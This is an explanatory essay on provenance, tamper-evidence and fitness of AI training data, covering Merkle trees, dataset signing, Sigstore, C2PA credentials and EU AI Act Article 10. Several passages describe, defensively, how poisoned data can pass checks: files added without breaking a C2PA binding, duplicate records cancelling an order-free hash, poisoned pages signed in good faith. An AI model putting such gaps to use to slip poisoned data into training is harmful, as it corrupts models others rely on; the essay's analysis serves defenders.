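# Provenance, tamper-evidence and the fitness of training data

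## What fitness, provenance and tamper-evidence mean

A training corpus is the collection of text, images or other records from which an AI model learns. The largest corpora hold billions of records, mostly copied from the public web, and the people who train a model on one can read only a tiny sample. For the rest, they rely on indirect assurances, including provenance and tamper-evidence. Provenance is where data came from and what people or programs did to them afterwards. A provenance record is a claim about that history and may be false. To provide tamper-evidence, the curator (whoever chooses, filters and publishes the corpus) can attach a digital signature, a value computed with a secret key, which lets anyone check later whether the data have changed. Fitness is separate from both and means how well a corpus suits a stated use, for a stated population and task.

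Suppose a curator collects the full text of English-language patents, signs the collection and publishes it. Two teams download it, and the signature verifies for both. The first team wants a model that drafts and classifies patents in English, and the corpus is close to ideal for that. The second wants an assistant that answers medical questions from Yoruba speakers. The corpus contains a good deal of pharmacology, but all of it is in English and worded like patent claims. It contains no Yoruba, no information about which medicines Nigerian pharmacies stock, and no patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The corpus is therefore fit for only the first team's purpose, although both teams have the same bytes and the same valid signature. A check that takes only the bytes and the signature as input must give both teams the same answer, so it cannot determine whether the corpus is fit for a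 particular purpose.

### How developers build a web corpus

Most corpora are less tidy than a set of patents. A language model's corpus usually starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links between web pages and saves what it finds. Instead of running their own crawl, many developers use the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has published billions of pages. A crawl misses pages behind a login, pages whose owners have opted out of crawling, and many pages that few others link to.

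Software then extracts the text, discarding menus, advertisements and code and keeping what looks like the body of the page. A language identifier keeps pages in the wanted languages, and hand-written rules or a trained classifier remove pages that appear to be of poor quality. Another program removes copies and near-copies so that the model is not trained on the same text many times. The developers then decide how much of the corpus should be web text, books or computer code, and which small collections to repeat. Image corpora also need captions, which often come from short descriptions that web authors attach to their pictures or from another model. For smaller labelled datasets, people or software assign each record a category.

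Any of these steps can be harmless for one use of the data and ruin it for another. Yoruba spelling marks tones with accents and some sounds with a dot under the letter. *Oko* is a farm, *ọkọ* a husband, *ọkọ́* a hoe and *ọkọ̀* a vehicle. An extraction program that strips these marks turns all four into the same word, but would leave English patents almost unchanged. If the curator signs the finished corpus, the signature is equally valid for the damaged Yoruba and the English.

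### Fitness for use

The idea that quality depends on use is older than machine learning. "Fitness for use" was already a phrase in writing on product quality when Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied it to data. They defined data quality as data that are "fit for use by data consumers", then asked consumers what that involved. Twenty-five people in industry and 112 business students with work experience named 179 attributes of good data. Wang and Strong mailed a questionnaire with 118 attributes to 1,500 business-school alumni and got 355 usable replies. They condensed the answers into twenty dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people rate alike. A sorting exercise with thirty more participants reduced these to fifteen, in four groups. The intrinsic group includes accuracy and objectivity. The contextual group covers qualities that depend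 on the task, such as relevance and timeliness. The last two groups cover how clearly a system presents the data and how easily people can get at them.

Wang and Strong first grouped completeness with accuracy, but moved it to the contextual group after twelve of the eighteen people in the first round of sorting put it with relevance and only four put it with accuracy. The patent corpus shows how completeness can depend on context, since it may be a complete record of patents yet lack everything the medical team needs.

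Provenance fared worse in the same study. The nearest dimension was traceability, which covered data that are well documented, easily traced and verifiable. It came eleventh of twenty in importance, and Wang and Strong dropped it, citing its modest rank and the sorters' failure to agree on where it belonged. The rank cannot have counted for much, because they kept reputation, which came twelfth. Believability came first, so these respondents cared much more about whether they could believe their data than about whether they could trace them. That may not carry over to training data. Someone who works with a company's own sales database usually knows where the figures came from and has little need of a record, unlike a developer with a few billion web pages.

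The current international standard for machine-learning data still ties quality to use. Part 1 of *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC 5259, 2024) defines data quality as data meeting an organisation's requirements "for a specified context". It defines data provenance separately, as information on a dataset's origin, proof of its authenticity, "or a record of past and present ownership", so a list of owners would be enough. Part 2 lists 23 quality characteristics and treats traceability separately from accuracy, completeness, relevance and representativeness, so a corpus can do well on traceability and badly on the others. The European standards bodies adopted Part 2 unchanged in May 2025.

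Both definitions can leave out the people who will use the trained model. Wang and Strong leave the judgement to the people who use the data, and ISO/IEC measure quality against the organisation's requirements. For a training corpus, both usually mean the developer. If the developer didn't think to require Yoruba, a corpus without it passes, and the Yoruba speakers who later use the model have no say in that decision.

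### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, takes those people into account in its article on data. The text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page includes the amendments of July 2026. Under the third paragraph, data for training, validation and testing must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and the provider must keep out errors and gaps "to the best extent possible". The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people on whom the system will be used. The fourth paragraph adds that the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. A provider may combine several data sets to meet the criteria, so one can fill a gap in another. *Recital 67*, part of the Act's explanatory text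 and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the criteria to data sets "including the labels".

The qualifying words matter because no large corpus is free of errors, and the binding text does not require one to be. The Commission's summary, at the top of the same page, leaves these words out and refers to data that are representative and free of errors, but it is marked as having no legal force.

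Origin appears separately, in the second paragraph, which lists eight matters that a provider's data practices must cover. One of the eight covers both data collection processes and the "origin of data". A provider with a flawless record of where every file came from has therefore dealt with only part of one item, and still has to show that the data are relevant and representative.

Article 10 covers only high-risk systems, and where such a system involves no training, it covers only the testing data. High-risk systems are either AI used in sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and policing, or AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the European Commission's *Timeline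 for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their makers change the design significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

A patent-drafting tool would probably fall outside Article 10. If a company sold the Yoruba assistant in the EU as a medical device that needs outside assessment, Article 10 would apply to it from August 2028, perhaps in a weaker form. The amendments let the Commission limit the data requirements for such products where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where.

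Standards committees are still working out how to measure "sufficiently representative". The *Artificial Intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards institute, describes a European standard, with the planned number prEN 18284, that will define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, outlined a draft from the working group he convenes. The draft has one chapter on raw data and another on annotations, and both have a clause on poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, that refers to separate work on cybersecurity. The drafters thus treat attacks on the data mainly as a security problem and keep fitness within their own work. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, treated the statistical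 properties mentioned in an earlier draft of the Act as something a developer could prove cryptographically without revealing the data.

### Authenticity, reliability and accuracy

Archivists distinguish three properties of a record that discussions of training data tend to merge. A record is authentic if it is what it is said to be and nobody has tampered with it. It is reliable if it can be trusted as a statement of fact, which depends on who made it, whether that person was in a position to know, and how carefully they followed a procedure. It is accurate if its contents are correct.

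The patents show that a document can be authentic without being reliable or accurate in everything it reports. A patent is authentic if the US patent office issued it and nobody has altered it since. It is also a highly reliable record of what the applicant claimed and when, because the office controls the procedure. But its laboratory results may be neither reliable nor accurate. US practice allows applicants to include "prophetic" examples, which describe experiments that nobody has run, as long as they don't write them in the past tense. A model that learned pharmacology from such passages would learn some results that never happened.

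Authenticity also applies to a corpus at two levels, the whole collection and the individual page. A curator's signature can show that the collection is the one the curator approved, but not that a given page came from the hospital named on it, which the curator may never have checked.

### Two meanings of integrity

Some of the confusion comes from the standard definitions. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, defined provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which "can be used to form assessments about its quality, reliability or trustworthiness". The US intelligence community goes further, defining data integrity as how far people can trust data because of their origin and history and because they follow business rules. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National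 Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives this definition in a footnote. For data in movement, the footnote defines integrity more narrowly, as the degree to which the data have "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly". The US standards agency, NIST, uses only a narrow sense in its guidance on cryptographic keys, where integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since their creation, transmission or storage.

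Ordinary users may lean towards the broad sense as well. In Wang and Strong's survey, ratings for "the integrity of the data" fell into the same group as ratings for "accurate", "correct" and "error-free". This is weak evidence, since the method groups attributes that people find equally important, even if people don't take them to mean the same thing.

The broad sense can reasonably be defended, because origin is evidence about quality, and often the only evidence available. A page on malaria treatment from a national health ministry is more credible than one from a shop that sells supplements, and a developer who knows which is which can act on the difference. The W3C wording goes no further than this, since someone still has to make the assessment. But inferring quality from a source works only where the source has a good record on what the model is meant to learn, and the patent office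 has no such record on whether drugs work. The inference also applies to each page separately, so it can't show what the whole dataset lacks, and a million pages from trustworthy sources can still contain no Yoruba.

Including trust in the definition of integrity causes a practical problem. The NSA guidance recommends verifying integrity with checksums and cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when the data change. These detect only alteration. Under the broad definition, a team that runs such a check and reports "integrity verified" has told its managers that the data deserve some trust, even though the check could not have caught a dosage that was wrong from the start. "Integrity" is therefore better reserved for the narrow property that the data have not changed since a given moment. Tamper-evidence means that a later change can be detected, though not prevented.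 The choice of moment matters because any error already in the data when the curator computes the hash becomes part of the version that later checks confirm.

A corpus with a valid signature and a true provenance record can still have four kinds of problem. It may be unrepresentative, with a make-up that does not match the population it is meant to stand for, as with the missing Yoruba. Its labels, captions and tags may be wrong. It may be contaminated with material that should not be there, such as illegal images, spam, or questions from a test that developers will later use to grade the model. The fourth problem is harder to call a defect, because every filter expresses somebody's view of which text is worth keeping, and people who disagree about that may have no correct answer to measure the corpus against. Article 10 comes closest to addressing this where it requires a provider's data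 practices to cover design choices and the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

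## What a hash and a signature prove about a dataset

A corpus can run to many terabytes, so a curator signs a hash of it instead of the data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

If a curator hashes the whole corpus as one file, checking a single record requires all the others, and a mismatch doesn't show where the change was. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by hashing each record separately and then combining the hashes in pairs.

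### From records to a signed root

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, describes such a tree for about 9,600 recordings of road traffic, each labelled with a type of vehicle. The tree starts from a row of leaves, one for each record. A leaf is a hash of the record's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files. For a record with a single file, the leaf is

$$\ell_i = H(\mathrm{id}_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, H(x_i))$$

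where $H$ is the hash function, $x_i$ is the file, $y_i$ is its label and $\|$ means joining pieces of data end to end. The pieces need fixed lengths or separators. Without them, record 1 with label 23 and record 12 with label 3 would both begin "123", and if their files were the same they would share a leaf.

Software then hashes neighbouring leaves together, and does the same with the results until only one hash is left. The parent of two neighbouring hashes $a$ and $b$ is

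$$p = H(a \,\|\, b)$$

and the last hash is the Merkle root. With four records, the root is

$$r = H\big(H(\ell_1 \,\|\, \ell_2) \,\|\, H(\ell_3 \,\|\, \ell_4)\big)$$

Any change to a record changes its leaf, every hash above that leaf, and the root.

The curator signs the root with a secret key and publishes the signature and the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. An intruder who replaced the data could also replace an unsigned hash on the same server, but couldn't sign the new hash without the secret key.

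Curators can also publish the signed root in an append-only log, a public list whose operator can't alter old entries without detection. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. The signer's program creates a new pair of keys. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate, often valid for only ten minutes, that links the public key to that account. The program signs the hash, sends the hash, signature and certificate to the log, and gets back a proof that the entry is there. The signer can then delete the secret key, so a thief has little time to steal it. Users can check that they have the same version as everyone else, and signers can watch the log for entries someone else made in their name.

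Before training, the trainer rebuilds the tree from the downloaded data and compares its root with the signed one. In Dahme's design, the trainer does this before loading any data and aborts if the roots differ. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper on model signing by CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends checking right after download and ideally again just before use, since the second check also catches changes made in between.

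### Checking one record among a million

Suppose a dataset has 1,048,576 (2^20) records. Pairing the leaves gives 524,288 parents, and after 20 rounds of pairing only the root is left. If a researcher wants to confirm that one record belongs to the signed dataset, the curator sends her the record and 20 hashes, one from each level below the root. The first is the leaf next to hers, the second is the neighbour of their parent, and so on. She computes her record's leaf, combines it with the first hash, combines the result with the second, and continues through all 20. At each step, she uses the record's position, written as 20 binary digits, to determine whether the neighbour goes on the left or the right. She then compares the final result with the signed root.

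The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, however large the records are. Doubling the dataset adds only one hash, so checking one record in a billion takes 30. But the researcher has checked only one record. To check the others for changes, she would have to rebuild the whole tree from the full data.

The computing time is modest even then. Meiklejohn and colleagues took 96 seconds to build a more elaborate tree with 100 million entries, and tens of microseconds to produce or check a proof about one of them. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing a one-terabyte file took just over 13 minutes, about a fifth of the time it took to save the file.

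### Labels changed before and after signing

Suppose one of the million records is a recording of a truck, correctly labelled "truck". After the curator signs, someone with access to a download server changes the label to "car". This changes the leaf, the nineteen hashes between the leaf and the root, and the root itself. The root no longer matches the one the curator signed, so the trainer rejects the data.

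Now suppose an annotator typed "car" by mistake before the curator built the tree. The leaf contains the wrong label, the curator signs a root that depends on it, and every faithful copy passes every check. If a user later listens to the recording and corrects the label, the corrected copy fails the check, just as a sabotaged one would, until the curator signs a new version.

A check also covers only what the curator put into the leaves. Many datasets keep their labels in a separate file, and if the curator hashes only the recordings, the check will not detect changes to the labels, even those made after signing.

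### What verification establishes and assumes

| A successful check establishes that | provided that |
|---|---|
| the trainer has the same bytes that the signer hashed | nobody can find two inputs with the same hash |
| the holder of a particular key approved those bytes | the owner has kept the key secret and the signature algorithm is sound |
| the signed root existed by a certain time | the log or timestamping service is honest |

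The time in the last row is only an upper limit on when the data was collected. A root logged in March 2026 may belong to pages that a crawler collected the week before or in 2019.

The signer also needs to start from an unaltered copy, since an intruder may have changed the files on the curator's computer before the curator hashed them.

Signing keys are hard to keep secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 search that found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets. Such a token can let a stranger upload files under someone else's name, and signing keys can leak in the same way.

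The soundness of the algorithms became a more pressing question in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards were unaffected. Days earlier, the NSA (2026) had advised operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Dahme's design already uses one of the US post-quantum standards, ML-DSA, for its signatures. He chose it because training records may matter for a decade or more, so an attacker could save signed records today and forge new ones once a quantum computer can break the older algorithms. Sigstore's default in 2025 was ECDSA, an older algorithm that such a computer would break.

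### Tools for signing datasets

The main tools were first built for models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry group, publishes a format in which the producer lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list. A user who needs only some of the files can check just those. *From Model to Trust*, a conference talk (Maruseac, 2025), extended the method to datasets and other associated files, with all the hashes in a single list. Combined with records of what went into each model, such lists could help a company find every model it had trained on a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned. CoSAI also expects the approach to work for datasets "once the software components are in place". Large corpora often pack many thousands of records into each file, so a mismatch shows which file changed but not which record.

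In the design by Meiklejohn and colleagues, a trainer publishes a Merkle root for the training data and can later prove whether an individual record is in the tree without revealing the rest. Each record has only one possible place in the tree, so the trainer can prove its absence by showing that the place is empty. This could help in a copyright dispute, but the proof covers only exact matches. If the trainer had used a copy of the disputed article with one comma removed, the proof that the original is absent would still be valid.

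Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap. The tree does not prove that the trainer used those data, so a company could publish the root of a clean corpus and train on another one. They suggest closing the gap with zero-knowledge proofs of training, which are still too slow for large models, or with trusted hardware, which isolates a computation and signs a report of what ran.

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) describe a hardware-based prototype from Intel Labs that produces a signed record each time a step in the pipeline changes the data or the model. The record's format is based partly on C2PA, a standard for media files. They tested the prototype on the fine-tuning of two language models. They assume that the hardware and the cryptography have no known flaws, that organisations protect their keys, and that the people who run the log and check the records are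 honest. They do not assume that producers are honest, since producers may leave out or misdescribe what went into a model.

Training itself creates another difficulty. Trainers usually shuffle the data and often mix several sources, whereas a Merkle root depends on the order of the records. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, get round this by adding hashes together, since a sum is the same in any order:

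$$\mathrm{LtHash}(M_1, \dots, M_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h(M_i) \bmod q$$

In Sentry, each record's hash $h(M_i)$ is a row of 32 numbers between 0 and 65,535. The program adds the rows column by column and discards any overflow, so $q$ is 65,536. As batches of shuffled data arrive on the graphics processor, the program keeps a running total for each source, and at the end it compares each total with the one that source signed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, loading, checking and preparing the data on the graphics processor took as little as a twenty-seventh of the time needed on an ordinary processor. Storing a hash with each photograph added 6.5% to the size of the dataset.

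The totals are complete only after a full pass through the data, so a trainer who finds a mismatch has already trained the model on the altered records and has to discard that work. Under the formula above, the hashes of 65,536 copies of one record add up to zero, so somebody could insert that many copies without changing the total unless the signer also states the number of records. Gan and Ghodsi describe a hash of the raw data, such as the pixels of an image, with the label stored beside it, so anyone who adopts the method should make sure that the hash covers the label too.

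A team may also want to compare datasets that it can't share, for example because they contain personal information. *Datasig*, a prototype from the security company Trail of Bits, produces fingerprints for this purpose. It hashes every record, puts the results through 400 further hash functions and keeps the smallest value from each. For any one function, the chance that two datasets have the same smallest value equals their overlap, which is the number of records they share divided by the number of distinct records across both. The proportion of the 400 values that match therefore estimates the overlap. Trail of Bits tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by comparing the 60,000 training images with half of them. The true overlap was 50% and the estimate was 52.5%.

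An estimate of overlap is a poor test for tampering. If someone replaced one of the 60,000 images, all 400 values would stay the same about 99% of the time, whereas a Merkle root would change every time. Datasig can help show whether two models were trained on largely the same data, but detecting a single altered label requires an ordinary hash.

### Why a signature is neutral about content

A correct signing algorithm produces a valid signature for whatever bytes a curator signs. If a curator signed a well-labelled medical corpus, the same corpus with its labels shuffled at random, and a file of zeros, all three signatures would be valid. A valid signature alone therefore cannot distinguish a fit corpus from an unfit one. A stronger algorithm or a longer key would not help, because it only makes forgery harder, and none of these signatures is forged.

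The San Francisco airport museum's use of signatures shows how limited the guarantee is. *Asserting claims* (Cope, 2026) describes how the museum signs the embeddings it publishes. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a picture so that software can find similar pictures. Nobody can tell by looking whether an embedding is intact, so the museum signs a hash of each one to let users confirm that it is the one the museum published. A model can compute slightly different embeddings for the same picture on different occasions, and if the museum signed both, the signatures would not help a user decide which was better.

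An organisation can examine a corpus before signing it. A hospital might have doctors recheck a thousand labels and sign only if fewer than ten are wrong. Users who knew about this rule and trusted the hospital to follow it could then learn something about the labels from its signature. But the evidence would come from the doctors' work, and a printed statement from the hospital would be as informative if users could be sure it was genuine.

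Software companies have signed programs for decades, and some malware has carried valid signatures. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, included components signed with keys stolen from two hardware makers. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, the attackers inserted their code into the company's build process, and SolarWinds signed the resulting update and sent it to its customers. The attackers did not need to steal a key, although CoSAI gives the attack as another case of leaked keys. The signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds. Similarly, a curator who crawls a poisoned web page and then signs the corpus puts a valid signature on poisoned data.

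Signed malware is in one respect easier to remedy than an unfit dataset. Once investigators find the malware, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate and customers can remove the program. An unfit dataset may contain nothing malicious, so there may be no grounds for revoking anything. Even if its curator withdraws it, models already trained on it don't change.

### A signature as indirect evidence

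The signing algorithm works on any data, but curators choose whether to use it. A curator careful enough to sign a corpus may also have checked its labels. If careful curators sign more often than careless ones, a signature is some evidence that the corpus is fit for training.

Suppose that half of 1,000 corpora are fit for a certain use, and that curators sign 60% of the fit ones and 40% of the unfit ones.

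| | Signed | Unsigned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Unfit | 200 | 300 | 500 |

Of the 500 signed corpora, 300 are fit, so a signature raises the probability of fitness from 50% to 60%. In the notation of probability,

$$P(\text{fit} \mid \text{signed}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

The lack of a signature lowers the probability that a corpus is fit to 40%. If a law made signing compulsory, all 1,000 corpora would have signatures and 500 would be fit, so the probability for a signed corpus would return to 50%.

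A signature's value as evidence depends on the difference between the signing rates for fit and unfit corpora. If curators signed only 5% of the unfit corpora and still signed 60% of the fit ones, a signature would raise the probability that a corpus is fit to 92%. If curators with something to hide signed more often than others, a signature would lower that probability. Overall signing rates don't show which of these cases is closest to the truth. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face use the site's own signing feature, which may mean that only unusually careful people sign, or only people whose employers require it.

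Care also matters more for some kinds of fitness than for others. A careful curator probably makes fewer labelling mistakes, but even a careful curator of the English patents has no reason to include Yoruba text.

When a publisher signs everything, a signature no longer distinguishes one item from another, even if no law requires signing. According to CoSAI, the chip maker Nvidia has signed every model it has published in its own catalogue since March 2025. Customers can now detect an altered copy of any of them, but the signature doesn't help them choose among Nvidia's models.

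Something similar happened to the padlock in web browsers. It means that the browser has an encrypted connection to whoever controls the site's address, and that person may be a fraudster. A banner on the NSA's website explains ownership and connection separately. The .gov address shows that a site belongs to a US government body, and the padlock shows that the visitor has connected to it safely. Cope recalls that the certificates behind the padlock were a chore and a yearly expense until a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began giving them away. Fraudulent sites could then get them as easily as honest ones. In 2023 Google dropped the padlock from Chrome's address bar, partly because many users took it as a sign that a site was trustworthy. Free certificates were still a great improvement because they protected far more people's connections from eavesdropping and tampering. Signing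 every dataset could protect downloads in the same way, though a signature would then no longer distinguish one dataset from another.

### Accountability

Signatures also make it harder for curators to disown what they have published. Suppose a curator signs a corpus together with a statement that fewer than 2% of its labels are wrong, and an auditor finds that 9% are. The auditor can show that her copy matches the signed root, so the curator can't claim that she examined an old version or one that somebody else had damaged. CoSAI bases its whole approach on using signatures to link claims to their authors, so that users who discover a claim was false can trust its author less in future.

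Even compulsory signing could be useful if the prospect of exposure led curators to repair unfit corpora. In the example with 1,000 corpora, a legally required signature left the probability of fitness at 50%. If curators repaired 100 of the unfit corpora, 600 would be fit, and the probability for signed corpora as a group would be 60%.

Accountability depends on someone doing the audit and on the signer having a reputation to lose. A hospital that signs a false statement may damage its reputation for years, while a person who opened an e-mail account last week to get a Sigstore certificate can open another. Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates on which Sigstore is modelled, also depends on people checking it. As Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, an entry in that log lets the owner of a web address discover a certificate that an authority should never have issued,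 but it doesn't guarantee that the certificate is good.

CoSAI also claims, in conflict with its own argument, that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if something fails. A signature can clear a producer of blame for a file that somebody else altered, but if the fault was in the original, the signature is evidence that the producer released the faulty file.

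## Content credentials applied to training data

A signed Merkle root makes changes to a dataset detectable but doesn't record where the data came from. Content credentials add signed statements about a file's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body under the Linux Foundation, develops the standard for them. C2PA designed the standard mainly for pictures, recordings and documents shared online, and has since published guidance on using it for training data.

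### What a manifest contains

Suppose a pharmacist in Ibadan photographs a box of tablets with a phone that supports content credentials. The phone's software adds a content credential, technically called a manifest, to the picture. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (version 2.3, December 2025), defines the manifest's parts.

The software first writes the assertions, each a single statement about the picture, such as the phone's model, the time, or the fact that a camera captured it. One assertion must be a hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to this exact file. The software then builds the claim, which lists every assertion with its hash, and signs the claim with a secret key. If someone later edits an assertion or the picture, it no longer matches the hash recorded for it.

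A manifest may also contain a soft binding, such as an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from how the picture looks. Software can use it to find a manifest that has become separated from its picture. A soft binding also matches altered copies, so it can't replace the hash.

The claim contains two lists of assertions, "created" and "gathered". The signer is responsible for the created assertions. The gathered ones come from elsewhere, often from a person, and the specification does not attribute them to the signer. If the pharmacist types the name of the drug as a caption, the caption belongs in the gathered list. A corpus builder who uses the caption as a label can show that it came with the picture, but the signer has not vouched for it.

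The signer is usually the phone or software, not the photographer, and it uses a certificate issued to its maker. A validator, the software that checks manifests, decides which signers to accept by using trust lists of certificate authorities. C2PA maintains a list for authorities that certify hardware and software, and users can add others.

### What a validator reports

A validator returns a code for each check. These are the main ones for a single file:

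| Check | Success | Failure or notice |
|---|---|---|
| The signer's certificate leads to a trust list | `signingCredential.trusted` | `signingCredential.untrusted` |
| The signature matches the claim | `claimSignature.validated` | `claimSignature.mismatch` |
| A trusted service confirms the time of signing | `timeStamp.trusted` | `timeStamp.untrusted` (notice only) |
| The issuer had not revoked the certificate | `signingCredential.ocsp.notRevoked` | `signingCredential.ocsp.revoked` |
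| Each assertion matches its hash in the claim | `assertion.hashedURI.match` | `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` |
| The file matches the hard binding | `assertion.dataHash.match` | `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` |

The timestamp matters for a corpus that people will use for years. Without it, the validator compares the certificate's dates with the current date, so an untouched picture can fail validation once the certificate expires. Version 2.3 also permits only signature algorithms that a large quantum computer could break.

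C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) reduces the codes to three results for ordinary users. "Valid" means the credential and the file are intact, "trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's trust list, and the third result is that the file has no credential.

None of the codes means that a statement is false. If the pharmacist photographs ampicillin and types "amoxicillin", every check can succeed and the result can be "trusted". C2PA acknowledges in its explainer for version 2.4 of the standard that credentials don't indicate whether provenance data are true, and that even true provenance can't show by itself that the content is accurate.

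The history may also be incomplete. If someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support credentials and then opens it in one that does, the manifest won't record the crop, but according to C2PA the new signer implicitly vouches for it. In a labelled dataset, the crop may have removed the object the label describes.

### Credentials for whole datasets

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the method to datasets. A dataset in a single file gets one credential containing the file's hash. Dataset formats generally have no place for a credential, so the curator stores it in a separate file. For a dataset of many files, the credential lists their locations and hashes. C2PA also suggests separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation partitions.

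The credential's list of file hashes is flat. For a billion files, the hashes alone would take up 32 gigabytes, and a user who wanted to confirm one file would need the whole list, whereas a Merkle tree would require only 30 hashes. Curators can shorten the lists by giving each folder its own credential.

C2PA says in its guidance that a dataset's hash can verify that no poisoning attack has modified it. The hash can detect only changes made after signing, so it would not reveal a picture that was doctored before the crawler collected it.

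A signed credential for a collection of files may not reveal that files have been added, even though C2PA's own description of poisoning includes adding malicious data. The technical specification does not require the credential's list to cover every file in a folder, and in it C2PA warns that this lets an adversary add files "without invalidating the binding". A validator reports an error if a listed file is missing or altered, but it doesn't check for extra files. A training script that loads everything in the folder would therefore train on the attacker's additions. To prevent this, the script can load only listed files, or the curator can pack the dataset into a ZIP archive, since the credential then also includes a hash of the archive's table of contents.

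C2PA's guidance also claims that, if each partition has a credential, people can analyse the partitions statistically to prove that they "were not cherry picked", represent one another and are "representative of the real world". The credentials help because they fix which files belong to each partition, so a developer and an outside auditor can study the same files. But any proof of fitness has to come from the analysis, and most of that analysis requires information that the credentials don't contain.

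She can compare the partitions with one another using only the files, but she needs outside figures, such as how many of the expected patients speak Yoruba, to compare them with the real world. If a developer divided the English patents at random into three partitions, the partitions would closely resemble one another, but none would contain any Yoruba. She can rule out cherry-picking only if she knows what the developer left out.

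Developers could use credentials to supply some of this evidence. If a developer signed the full pool of candidate files before choosing from it, an auditor with access to the pool could see what the developer discarded. A trusted timestamp on the test partition from before training began would show that the developer didn't assemble it after seeing the results. The developer could still have signed several test partitions and published only the one that gave the best results. Identical files have identical hashes, so anyone with the lists can also look for files that are in both the training and test partitions. This search will miss a picture that someone has saved again in another format.

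### Components that nobody can recheck

In C2PA, an ingredient is a file that goes into another file. Suppose a health ministry places the pharmacist's photograph in a poster. The design program validates the photograph, records the results in the poster's manifest and copies the photograph's manifest into the poster. When a corpus builder later downloads the poster, her validator can check the signature on the photograph's manifest again, but it can't recompute the photograph's hash, because the poster contains only a rescaled copy. For that check, she has to rely on the result the design program recorded.

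The specification also allows a quicker method. The validator checks only that the photograph's manifest has not changed since the program copied it, and accepts the program's earlier results for everything else.

An ingredient that fails validation can still go into the poster, as long as the program records the failure. A photograph with no credential produces only a notice, `ingredient.unknownProvenance`. The poster can therefore count as trusted even if every picture in it is of unknown origin.

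Corpus builders also break content credentials when they process their data. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format breaks its hard binding. Version 2.3 introduced credentials for plain text, stored as invisible characters, but a validator must reject the credential if only part of the text has been copied. Software that extracts the main text from web pages copies only part of the text, and may also delete the invisible characters.

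A curator can avoid the problem by keeping the original files next to the processed ones, but this takes much more storage. If copyright or privacy prevents the curator from sharing the originals, other people have to trust the curator's record of the checks.

Users of a finished model are in a weaker position because they can't check the hash of a dataset they can't download, even if the developer names it as an ingredient in the model's manifest and gives its location and hash. The C2PA white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) extends the chain to AI-generated pictures. A picture's manifest can refer to the model's training dataset, creating what C2PA calls a "verifiable, hash-bound association" between the picture and the training corpus. As with a published Merkle root, this shows only that the signer named a particular collection,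 not that the developer trained the model on it.

### Excluding declared synthetic media

Developers may want to keep AI-generated pictures out of a corpus, partly because a model trained on another model's output can pick up its mistakes. Content credentials can help them find pictures whose makers have declared them as AI-generated. When software creates a new file, it must record a source type in its credentials, usually from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for news media. The vocabulary has one value for images captured by a camera, another, `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, for media generated by an AI model, and others for mixtures, such as a photograph with AI-generated additions.

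A filter that only searches manifests for the value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` will make mistakes, because the value can describe an AI edit as well as a fully generated picture. In one of the white paper's examples, a program opens an existing picture and enhances it with AI, and the manifest gives the enhancement this value. The specification's examples of enhancement include noise reduction and sharpening, so the filter could throw out a real photograph because somebody had reduced its noise. To avoid this, the filter needs to check whether the value applies to the file's creation or to a later edit.

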